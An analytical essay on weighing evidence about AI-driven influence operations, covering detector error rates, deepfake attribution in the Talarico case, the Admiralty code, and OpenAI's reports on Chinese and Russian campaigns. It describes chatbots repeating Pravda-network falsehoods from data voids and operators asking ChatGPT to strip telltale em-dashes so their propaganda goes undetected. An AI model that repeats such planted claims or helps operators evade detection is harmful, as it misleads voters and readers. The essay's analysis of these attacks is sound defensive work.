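Provenance records such as Content Credentials are easily lost. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video that carried Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube indicated to viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. A screenshot also drops the record. An invisible watermark survives more handling, but people who run open-weight models can leave it out, so the absence of a watermark is almost no evidence that a picture is real.

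The presence of a watermark can also mislead. If a campaign volunteer uses an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph, the result may carry the same watermark as an image of an invented scene. The watermark would correctly identify the tool, but a reader who concluded from it that the event never happened would be wrong.

### How often detectors are wrong

An automated detector is a program that is trained on examples of human and AI work and scores new items. Two error rates matter: how often it flags human work (false alarms) and how much AI work it misses.

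The best detectors are now good at identifying AI-written English. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human passages, such as reviews, news stories and résumés, and on AI versions of them. One product, Pangram, wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of the human passages without missing much AI text. None of the others could do both. The passages were not political posts written in a second language, and even a perfectly accurate detector may flag a post that a sincere immigrant had ChatGPT correct.

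AI-made pictures and video are harder to identify. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024, much of it sent to a fact-checking service by users who found it suspicious. The best commercial detectors were right about 82% of the time on images, 89% on audio and 78% on video. Open-source detectors did much worse than they had on older laboratory collections. Later generators produce fewer of the flaws these detectors had learned to spot, but detectors also improve, so the figures are a rough guide to performance in late 2026.

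Most people are worse than detection software at recognizing AI-generated material. In a Microsoft quiz reported in 2025, more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments on whether images were real, and 62% of the judgments were correct. Practice can help a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use chatbots for writing to judge whether 300 articles were AI-generated, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one. People who confidently identify AI-generated material on X may not have had this practice.

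Operators also remove the signs of AI that people look for. In another case from February 2026, which OpenAI called "No Bell", a user who wrote pro-Russian articles for African news sites asked for text without em-dashes, because readers associate them with chatbots. One article on a Ghanaian site was garbled because it was missing the em-dashes from the original output. The absence of em-dashes is a poor reason to trust an article, and their presence doesn't show that AI wrote it, since many human writers use them.

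### Why a low false-alarm rate can mislead

Suppose an analyst runs a detector over 10,000 posts about an election, and AI wrote 1% of them. The detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. It would flag about 90 AI posts and 198 human ones, so most of the flagged posts would be human-written.

- Of the 100 AI posts, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 human posts, it flags 198.
- Of the 288 flagged posts, only 90 are AI-written, or 31%.

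More than two-thirds of the flags would be false. If the false-alarm rate were 0.5%, the detector would flag about 50 human posts, and 64% of its flags would be correct. At the original 2% rate, 92% of its flags would be correct if AI had written a fifth of the posts. A flag is therefore much more informative about a file already under suspicion than about one picked from a large pile.

The same arithmetic inflates estimates of how much AI content there is. In the example the detector flags 2.9% of posts, almost three times the true share. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct this:

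true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 1%. When AI posts are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change this estimate. An analyst who assumed a false-alarm rate of 2.5% instead of the true 2% would estimate the share of AI posts at about 0.4% rather than 1%. Claims that a given percentage of a debate is AI-generated need a published false-alarm rate, measured on similar posts.

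### Whether AI made the difference

Operators can use AI without gaining much from it. "Fish Food" offers a small natural test because one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the AI origin of the text.

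Follower counts seem to explain some of the difference in views, but not all of it. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The comparison includes no human-written tweets, so it can't show whether AI text does better or worse than a person's, but it does show that AI text alone does not bring an audience.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI changed an operation's output. It examines DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles from other sites. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant, and some of the instructions to the model appeared in the published articles. The researchers compared the site's output before and after the switch, and showed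 articles from both periods to American adults in a survey experiment.

The number of articles per day more than doubled, and the site covered a wider range of subjects. Readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI seems to have made the propaganda easier to produce without making each article more convincing. One site with no comparison group is weak evidence that AI made production easier, because Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch to AI and every news site had more to publish. The survey did not measure how many people would have come across the articles on their own.

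AI may also speed up influence operations. Darren Linvill, one of the study's co-authors, told PolitiFact that a handful of people can now run the whole process of spreading a fabricated story in a couple of days. He credited digital technologies in general, including email, automatic payments and AI. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), he and his colleague Patrick Warren discuss a newer paper that follows fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. If the aim is to change what people talk about, as the interview's introduction suggests, an operator needs a story that spreads, and AI is only one way to make one.

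### The claim that Russia "grooms" chatbots

The Pravda network consists of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. Some researchers think Russia uses it to fill the web with Kremlin claims so that chatbots absorb them, a theory known as "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. For each story, it gave every chatbot a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wanted to spread the story. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to Pravda articles.

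Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* when they put 13 questions to four chatbots. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed. They concluded that the chatbots referred to the network where reliable sources had written little, a situation known as a data void.

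The choice of questions can account for a gap of this size. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot repeats false claims in 2% of answers on well-covered subjects and 60% of answers on data voids. The same chatbot would have an overall rate of about 5% if 5% of the questions concerned data voids, and 31% if half of them did. NewsGuard also included questions designed to elicit the falsehood, which few ordinary users would ask.

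Later tests fit this explanation:

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 stories from Pravda sites, each asked in three ways | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 questions | 5% repeated disinformation |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 questions based on foreign propaganda | Chatbots mostly debunked it |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |

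*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a question from the August 2026 test that asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. The six chatbots did better overall than the four search engines, and *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) adds that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose neglected subjects and counted "contested" claims as well as false ones, finding rates of 70% for Claude and 71% for Mistral. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot* reports that a separate NewsGuard audit found Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of cases. None of these figures is the rate at which an average user would encounter Russian propaganda.

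Grooming also implies intent, which these tests don't measure. Operators trying to rank well in search engines would publish in much the same way. The tests also usually don't distinguish claims a model learned in training from claims it just found through a web search. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help, because a falsehood learned in training should persist, while one retrieved from a data void, where reliable sources are scarce, should mostly disappear. Chatbots very likely repeat the network's claims sometimes, and its operators plausibly want them to. The evidence that flooding the web has changed what models learn in training about well-covered subjects is weak.

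### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted two videos of a man who said he was a former pupil of Talarico's and falsely accused him of sexual assault. The videos had more than 850,000 views within a day. News reports described them as "likely AI-generated" and "Russia-linked", and the evidence for each label is different.

A video in which a man claims to be a former pupil of Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, and accuses him of mistreatment is likely AI-generated. Lead Stories reached the real former pupil by phone for *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He said that the man in the video was not him, that Talarico had never mistreated him, and that someone had probably used pictures from his Facebook account. His account establishes that the accusation is fabricated,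 but it is weaker evidence of AI, because the operators could have hired an actor. *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), from the activist outlet YAC News, reports that the group suspected here has repeatedly hired actors.

Lead Stories also ran the videos through a detector from the company Hive, which gave scores of 99.1% and 99.8%. These scores are not the probability that the videos are AI-made. If Hive's tool were only as accurate as the best video detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, one such score would raise the probability of AI, rather than an actor, from 50% to about 78%. The second score adds little, since the same people probably made both videos in the same way. Lead Stories also noticed stiff posture, lip movements that did not fit the sound, and a monotone voice. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist at Dartmouth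 College, ran his own analyses and told the Associated Press that AI had likely generated the video. Together, this evidence makes AI use about 95% likely.

Researchers attribute the Talarico videos to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that Linvill and Warren first spotted in late 2023. VIGINUM counted 77 of its operations up to March 2025. They typically began with a supposed witness on a throwaway account, moved to websites made to look like news outlets, and ended with Russian state media and embassies repeating the claims. The Talarico videos fit the first stage. They also resemble a 2024 video in which a supposed former student made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. But the press covered that video widely, so anyone could have copied it.

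Linvill also found that the accounts sharing the new material had shared earlier Storm-1516 content, which is harder to imitate. Some may belong to sincere partisans who share any attack on a Democrat. Suppose such accounts spread 90% of Storm-1516's videos and 15% of similar smears by others. Their sharing a video would then be six times as likely if Storm-1516 made it, which would raise a 50% probability to 86%. Similar fakes against two other Democratic Senate candidates, in Ohio and Maine, appeared within two weeks, which makes a Texan culprit less likely. Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) found that the Ohio video put AI-generated audio on a fake newscast.

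YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that Graphika attributed the deepfake to Storm-1516 with high confidence, and that Clemson University and ISD agreed. Because the three organisations study the same posts and the same earlier cases, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses. A probability of about 90% seems fair for the attribution.

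The link between Storm-1516 and the Russian state needs separate evidence. The US Treasury found in December 2024 that the GRU had paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news sites. A year later, Britain sanctioned the think tank for coordinating support for Storm-1516. Microsoft now also regards the group as a Russian state actor. If the state link is also 90% likely, the chance that a Russian state operation made these videos with AI is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%.

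Almost a day after the videos appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini and Copilot repeated the false claim. According to Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Google's AI Overview did too, citing pages that did not mention the matter. The claim was too recent to have entered the models through training, so it probably came from live web search. This was a clear case of a data void, since Lead Stories found no established outlet reporting the accusation when it searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October.

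The tools may also have tended to agree with the question's premise, which would explain the irrelevant citations. NewsGuard could test this by asking the same question about a candidate nobody had accused. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots at all. The 850,000 views on X during early voting would have been reason enough to post the videos.

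## Judging a source that withholds its evidence

Anyone could check much of the evidence about the Talarico videos, because the posts were public and the real former pupil answered his phone. When officials say that the Kremlin authorised a campaign, or an AI company says that provincial governments were paying for one, readers usually get the conclusion and little of the evidence for it. It helps to treat such a claim as testimony, since readers mainly learn that the source made it. Its weight depends on how much more often the source would make the claim if it were true than if it were false.

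Suppose a source would accuse a state in 90% of the cases where the accusation is true and in 30% of the cases where it is false, through honest mistakes or because the source has something to gain. The likelihood ratio is 3. A reader who initially thinks the accusation is 20% likely to be true, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to odds of 3 to 4, which is about 43%.

The 30% false accusation rate matters much more than the 90% detection rate. If the source never missed a true case, the reader would be 45% confident in the claim instead of 43%. If it made false accusations only 5% of the time, the reader would be 82% confident. So the most useful thing to find out about a source is what leads it to make false accusations.

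Governments keep most of what they learn secret, so it is unrealistic to expect them to speak up in 90% of true cases. If an agency speaks up in 9% of true cases and 3% of false ones, the ratio is still 3, and its statement still raises the reader's probability that the claim is true from 20% to 43%. But its silence lowers that probability only to 19%, because the agency usually stays silent either way.

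Most people seem to give information more weight when it is secret. In one of three foreign policy experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014), participants had to give advice about candidates for office abroad, and they let secret information influence that advice more than public information. The researchers wrote in The New York Times that people inflate the value of such information "simply because it is secret". Anonymity may have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that unattributed statements by officials can raise support for military action, because people infer that the policy is working. The instinct to trust secret information has some basis, since an intercepted order is both secret and valuable, but agencies also classify rumours.

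### Six questions about the source

1. What could the source see? OpenAI can see prompts, so its word on what users typed is worth a lot, but it cannot see a ministry's payments. An official who has read a summary knows less than the analyst who wrote it.
2. What does the source gain? A motive matters if it makes the statement more probable even when it is false. For the same reason, a statement that hurts the source deserves extra weight.
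3. What would an error cost it? Analysts who sign a public attribution risk their reputations. An unnamed official risks little by exaggerating, although leaking at all may cost a job.
4. Did it publish anything that outsiders can check? Account names, domains and dates let others look for mistakes. Accurate details about the accounts show that the source was careful, but they don't confirm who paid for the accounts.
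5. Do others with separate access agree? A platform that finds the same network in its own login data is a second witness. A newspaper that quotes the first source is not.
6. Does anyone with access dissent? One dissent from the people who know the subject best can outweigh a majority.

Access, motive and the cost of error give a rough likelihood ratio, which the other answers then move up or down.

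*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies (ODNI), requires analysts to describe what affects the quality of their sources, including access, motivation and possible bias. Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and tell their readers about significant differences in judgment between agencies. Those readers are mostly officials with security clearances. Public versions of the reports usually leave out the source descriptions, so outsiders have to judge the sources' access, motivation and possible bias themselves.

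### When several reports rest on one source

In circular reporting, one piece of information reaches a reader by several routes and looks like several pieces. If two newspapers quote the same official, who is the source with a ratio of 3 from the earlier example, and the reader counts both reports, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. The probability should stay close to 43%, because the second report makes it more certain that the official made the claim but adds almost no evidence that the claim is true.

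Agencies that share some of their information fall between these extremes. Suppose that when an accusation is false, a bad shared report misleads both agencies 20% of the time, and otherwise each has a separate 12.5% chance of making its own mistake. Each agency then makes the false accusation 30% of the time, as before, but both make it about 21% of the time, compared with 9% if they were fully independent. If the accusation is true and each has a separate 90% chance of making it, both do so 81% of the time. Their agreement is therefore about 3.8 times as likely when the accusation is true as when it is false, rather than the 9 times a naive reader would assume, and the reader ends with a 49% probability that it is true.

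### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have a standard way to rate a source separately from what the source reports. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. A letter rates the source and a number rates the information:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
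| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A good source can pass on a false report, and a known liar sometimes tells the truth, so it makes sense to rate the source's reliability separately from the report's credibility. If a source confirms 90% of true claims and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones, a claim that had a 1% chance of being true has only about an 8% chance after the source confirms it. A report from a "usually reliable" source can therefore still be very unlikely to be true.

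In practice, analysts don't keep the ratings apart very well. A 1968 study found that they mostly assigned matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and later research suggests that B2 is the most common. In 1975 Samet asked US Army captains to choose which of two camps was more likely to come under attack, given reports with different codes, and separately to turn each code into a probability. About a third of their choices did not match the probabilities they had given. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, have also criticised the definitions as vague, since "usually reliable" can mean very different things to different analysts.

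Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts were less consistent when the source's rating and the report's rating clashed, as in A5, an improbable report from an excellent source. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), a team that included Mandel, tested this again with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, who judged the same codes twice. The earlier result mostly disappeared, because the old scoring method tended to give smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, where people's answers to matching codes such as A1 and E5 fall. With a new method, both groups were most consistent on moderately mismatched codes such as A3. The team also rescored the analysts' answers from the 2023 experiments and found the same pattern. The public and the analysts gave broadly similar answers, so professional training does not seem to make the codes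 much clearer.

The code is more useful as a habit than as a measurement. A newspaper's readers would have to rate an unnamed official F, even if the reporter, who knows the name, would rate the same official B. A rating of 1 can also result from circular reporting, because it depends on confirmation by other sources, and an analyst may not know that those sources got their information from the same person.

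### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

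The agencies had much less access than their certainty implied. Their claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons plants depended almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, though several sources seemed to confirm it. Curveball said he had worked on the plants as a chemical engineer. The German service that handled him did not let American officers question him before the war, and he later admitted that he had made the story up. The Defense Intelligence Agency identified another source, a defector, as a fabricator in May 2002, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts kept using it.

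Some agencies dissented, and those that dissented on the nuclear question were right. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were probably not for enriching uranium. The shorter paper released to the public that month acknowledged that "some" thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not say that these included the centrifuge experts. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had also left out phrases such as "we judge" that were in the classified text.

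In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council with satellite photographs, recordings and drawings of the mobile plants. Austin Carson, a University of Chicago scholar of secrecy, remembers the presentation as a kind of theatre, with a script and a dozen staff members. The audience could see the photographs but had to trust Powell about what they showed. The drawings illustrated Curveball's story but were not evidence that it was true.

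Readers did have one source with separate access, the UN inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had carried out hundreds of inspections without finding stockpiles. Suppose this result had a 40% chance of happening if the weapons existed, and was certain if they didn't. A reader who was 80% sure the weapons existed should then have dropped to about 62%. Agreement among allied governments deserved much less weight, because they shared reports and all remembered that Iraq had hidden such weapons in the early 1990s.

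### The 2017 assessment of Russian interference

On 6 January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a declassified assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign to undermine faith in the election and damage Hillary Clinton. They said the public version did not include the full supporting evidence. The longest piece of evidence it did include was an annex about the broadcaster RT that US analysts had written in 2012.

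The agencies differed in their confidence in one judgment, that Putin aspired to help Donald Trump's chances of winning. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in it, while the NSA, which intercepts communications, had only moderate confidence. A confidence level rates the basis for a judgment, so the NSA was not saying that the judgment was false, but it was warning, as an agency with its own access to intelligence, that this part of the case had weaker support than the rest.

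Later evidence confirmed much of the assessment. In 2018 US prosecutors charged staff of the Internet Research Agency, whose managers had told them to attack Clinton and other candidates but spare Trump and Bernie Sanders. They also charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking Democratic targets and leaking what they stole. In April 2020 the Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee found the assessment sound and the different confidence levels reasonable. It found no sign of political pressure on the analysts.

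In July 2025 John Ratcliffe, whom Trump had appointed to run the CIA, published a review by the agency's own analysts. The reviewers criticised the rushed schedule, the unusually direct involvement of agency heads and the tight limits on who could see the evidence. They thought the judgment that Russia wanted to help Trump had not earned high confidence. According to the review, two senior CIA officials responsible for Russia had objected to that judgment at the time as weakly supported and unnecessary, and John Brennan, then the director, had overruled them. The reviewers also criticised a reference to the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump paid for by his opponents.

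The reviewers did not reject the finding that Russia had interfered, but Ratcliffe announced that Brennan and other former leaders had manipulated intelligence to "get Trump". Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee went further than the CIA's reviewers in a report that the administration declassified the same month. They argued that the judgment about helping Trump depended on an unclear fragment of a single report. Brennan and James Clapper, the former director of national intelligence, defended their work and said that the dossier had not been a basis for the conclusions. Democrats pointed to the Senate committee's findings.

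Almost everyone in this dispute had something to gain. Brennan and Clapper were defending their reputations, and Ratcliffe serves a president who has repeatedly rejected the findings about 2016, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). The most informative statements are therefore those that went against the speaker's interests. Republican senators endorsed an assessment that embarrassed their own president, and reviewers working for his CIA director did not overturn its main finding. On the other side, two CIA Russia specialists objected to a conclusion that their own director wanted. Russia almost certainly ran a campaign to damage Clinton. Helping Trump was probably one of its aims, but the NSA's moderate confidence better described the secret evidence for that.

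### The midterm assessments of 2026

The New York Times reported on 18 September 2026 that, according to classified US assessments, the Kremlin had authorised another online campaign. The public has seen none of the assessments' text. Readers first need to know whether the assessments exist and reach that conclusion, and then whether the conclusion is correct.

Press reports are good evidence that the assessments exist. The Times cited current and former officials, and Drozdiak, writing for Bloomberg in October, cited people familiar with US intelligence who described Russia as the most active country. She credited the Times and The Washington Post with reporting the analysis first. Even if she spoke to different people, they could well have read the same documents. Her story therefore makes it very likely that the documents exist, but it is weak support for their conclusion.

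The conclusion is still probably correct. Russia has run online operations in every federal election cycle since 2016, according to declassified assessments that NV mentions. If that record led a reader to think, before the news, that the Kremlin was 75% likely to authorise another, testimony with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the estimate to 90%. A reader who distrusts the agencies' new assessment may also have reason to doubt the 75%, since it depends partly on their earlier ones.

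The officials' restraint also makes them more credible. They told the Times that the campaign looked smaller and less coordinated than some earlier ones, and that they had found no attempt to compromise voting equipment. Someone who wanted to cause alarm would probably have left this out. Graphika, using public posts, separately attributed a series of apparently AI-generated videos about Democratic Senate candidates to Operation Overload, a network it considers linked to the Kremlin. This is evidence that a campaign exists, although public posts can't show who authorised it. But NV's summary gives no confidence level for the assessments and mentions no dissent, so outsiders can't tell whether all the agencies agreed.

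The evidence about AI is more mixed. Drozdiak opens by saying that Russia, Iran and China are using AI tools to "turbocharge" disinformation before the midterms. In the next paragraph, she describes a worry that operators could use AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, as they had elsewhere, but adds that it wasn't clear they were doing so. One researcher she quotes pointed to their record in Europe and asked why they wouldn't do the same in the US. That record is a reason for a high starting probability, but it isn't new evidence.

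### OpenAI's report on criticism of data centres

OpenAI published more than US intelligence did about the midterms. Its June 2026 announcement on the Chinese accounts includes screenshots of posts and summaries of what users asked for. Readers still have to trust the company for most of the steps between a post on X and a government in China:

| Part of the claim | What OpenAI shows | What readers take on trust |
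|---|---|---|
| Users made the posts with ChatGPT | Screenshots of the posts and images | That the same text and images are in its logs |
| The users were in China | A statement that they wrote in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs | The prompts, and any other signs of location |
| The data-centre users worked for a private firm with provincial-level government clients | A summary of their work reports | Whatever identifies the firm and its clients |
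| The tariff users had ties to China's security system | Topics of their requests, such as protests and petitioners, and their term for their accounts, "water army" | The full wording and context |
| Accounts alleging a ChatGPT data leak belonged to the same network | Screenshots of accounts reposting each other, or quoting the same post | That innocent accounts did not behave in the same way |
| The alleged leak never happened | A denial | The denial |

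OpenAI has excellent access to evidence linking ChatGPT to the posts, but its access gets worse for the claims further down the table. None of the accounts that spread the data-leak rumour seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had no logs tying them to the cluster and relied on their public behaviour. Accounts from both groups once quoted the same post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting it looked fake, with few or no followers and creation dates in late 2025. This is decent evidence of a common operator, but a commercial spam network with several clients could produce it too. X had independently suspended the accounts, which supports the claim that they were fake but not that they were Chinese in origin.

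The rumour is also where the company's motive is strongest, because OpenAI has an obvious interest in denying a leak. The rumour could also have started innocently. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that a breach at Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed its web traffic, had exposed the names and email addresses of some business customers. The company said the breach had exposed no chats. Even if that is accurate, a worried customer who half understood the news might have posted something similar to what the fake accounts did.

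OpenAI's interest in the data-centre debate is just as plain, since it depends on data centres and benefits from announcing that Chinese operators were stirring up opposition to them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the industry. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to fuel Republicans' and AI supporters' claims of foreign meddling.

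OpenAI's motive probably affected what it chose to publish and emphasise more than whether it told the truth. The company reported that neither campaign had spread much, and it called the American argument over data centres a legitimate debate. A company inventing a plot to discredit its critics would be unlikely to write this. OpenAI also hedged its attributions with "likely". It reported that an account from the tariff campaign had shared images posted earlier by a Chinese network, but said this was not enough to prove a connection.

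Yet OpenAI also argued that the operations matter because they reveal what Chinese operators intend. It noted that the campaign against OpenAI came as Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and followed a Communist Party meeting that made AI a priority. It compared this campaign with one in 2022 against rare-earth companies that competed with China. The earlier campaign makes the claim more plausible, because it shows that Chinese operators have attacked foreign companies before. The timing is weak evidence, because the US and China disputed trade and technology for much of 2025.

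Most published criticism has been about whether the findings matter. TechSpot objected that the campaigns had little or no effect and that Americans' opinions of data centres needed little swaying. PC Gamer questioned whether residents protesting against nearby data centres feel they were consulted democratically. It also warned that politicians who support data centres would use the findings to blame foreign interference, whatever OpenAI had concluded. Neither publication disputed that the accounts existed. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it hadn't read the report but opposed "groundless attacks or smears". The embassy would have responded this way whether or not the claim was true, so its denial is not evidence either way.

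Others also strengthened OpenAI's claim as they repeated it. OpenAI wrote of "PRC-origin influence operators" testing narratives against AI infrastructure. Five days later the Washington think tank FDD (2026) applied the same quotation to "Beijing", turning an operation from China into one by its government. FDD cited the rare-earths campaign as support, but OpenAI had already made that comparison. Bloomberg wrote in its headline that the accounts "fuel" the pushback, although OpenAI had found no such effect. A reader of all three might think that three sources had established a successful government campaign, when one company had reported an unsuccessful campaign, probably by a contractor.

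There is about a 95% chance that the users were in China, and perhaps a 75% chance that they worked for government clients, given the company's summary of the work reports and the insults aimed at dissidents. The data-leak rumour is somewhat more likely than not to be linked to the same operators.

### Whether secrecy deserves the benefit of the doubt

According to an essay in War on the Rocks, secrecy protects sources and methods, lets advisers speak candidly and can contribute to international stability. Disclosing evidence can make it harder to collect more. In April 1986 Ronald Reagan quoted intercepted Libyan messages to show that Libya was behind the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, and according to later accounts Libya then changed its codes. AI companies face a smaller version of the same problem, since an operator who learns which signs gave him away will remove them.

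The essay also concedes that unscrupulous officials can abuse secrecy. In a famous American case, the widows of three civilians killed in a 1948 Air Force plane crash sued, and the government refused to release the accident report, saying it contained military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1953 without looking at the report. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about secret equipment. Secrecy also protected mistakes about Iraq. Outside experts could have tested the claim about the aluminium tubes much sooner if they had known who disagreed with it and why.

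Governments have also been right when they withheld their evidence. In early 2022 American officials repeatedly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, which it did on 24 February. On 3 February they also said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as a pretext. When a reporter asked for the evidence, the State Department's spokesman said he had just given it. No such video appeared. The warning may have made Russia drop the plan, or there may never have been one. Officials could claim success whether or not a video appeared, so they ran almost no risk of being proved wrong. The accusation therefore deserved less weight than the invasion warning, which anyone could check within weeks.

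If a source would withhold its evidence whether the evidence was strong or weak, the withholding has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no reason to believe or reject the claim. But officials can publish some facts with almost no harm, such as the confidence level, whether other agencies dissented, and whether the judgment depends on one source or several. Suppose officials would release these facts 70% of the time if their case was strong and 40% of the time if it was weak. Failure to release them then has a likelihood ratio of one half, and would lower a 60% belief that the case is strong to 43%. By this standard, the agencies did better in 2017 than in 2002, because they published the NSA's lower confidence along with their conclusion.

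## Inferring a larger programme from fragments

In February 2026 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account and concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running covert influence operations with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI could check its own logs for what the user typed, but it inferred the staff and fake accounts mostly from the user's descriptions of them. Readers want to know about the whole programme, but even a source that publishes everything it knows usually has only a fragment like this.

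Someone who infers a programme from a fragment may be making any of four claims:

| Claim | What it means | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | The state wants to do this | Strategy papers, requests to suppliers | Whether anyone built the tool |
| Capability | The state, or a firm it can hire, has a tool that works | Tests by outsiders, source code | Whether anyone has aimed it at an audience |
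| Use | Someone has aimed it at real people | Posts that match prompts, accounts with a known owner | Whether this was a trial or routine work |
| Scale | The work involves a certain number of people, accounts or dollars | Payrolls, budgets, counts by several investigators | Whether it persuaded anyone |

Evidence that a state uses AI for covert influence is also evidence of some capability, and usually of interest, but evidence of capability or interest is much weaker evidence of use. Suppose 95% of the states that use AI for covert influence have shown interest in doing so, and so have 60% of the states that don't. A sign of interest then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a 30% probability of use only to about 40%.

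Scale is the hardest of the four to establish because it depends on how many operations nobody has found. If investigators have found 12 operations and that is 60% of the total, the state runs about 20. If it is 5%, the state runs about 240. Biologists face the same problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. If one company finds 20 of a state's operations, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, the first company found a third of the second company's list. It therefore probably found about a third of all operations, which suggests a total of 60.

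The method assumes the two searches are independent. If both companies mainly catch careless operators, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If each watches only its own service, the lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. AI companies and platforms also count different things, so the published figures don't support this calculation for any state.

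### One user's "cyber special operations"

The account that OpenAI banned belonged to the user who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Most of the user's requests, however, were to polish periodic status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to these reports:

- 300 operators worked on influence operations in the user's province, and other provinces had equivalent teams.
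- The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake.
- They were active on more than 300 foreign platforms, where they had made tens of thousands of posts, and had made millions more on Chinese networks.
- They had over 100 tactics, including false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended.

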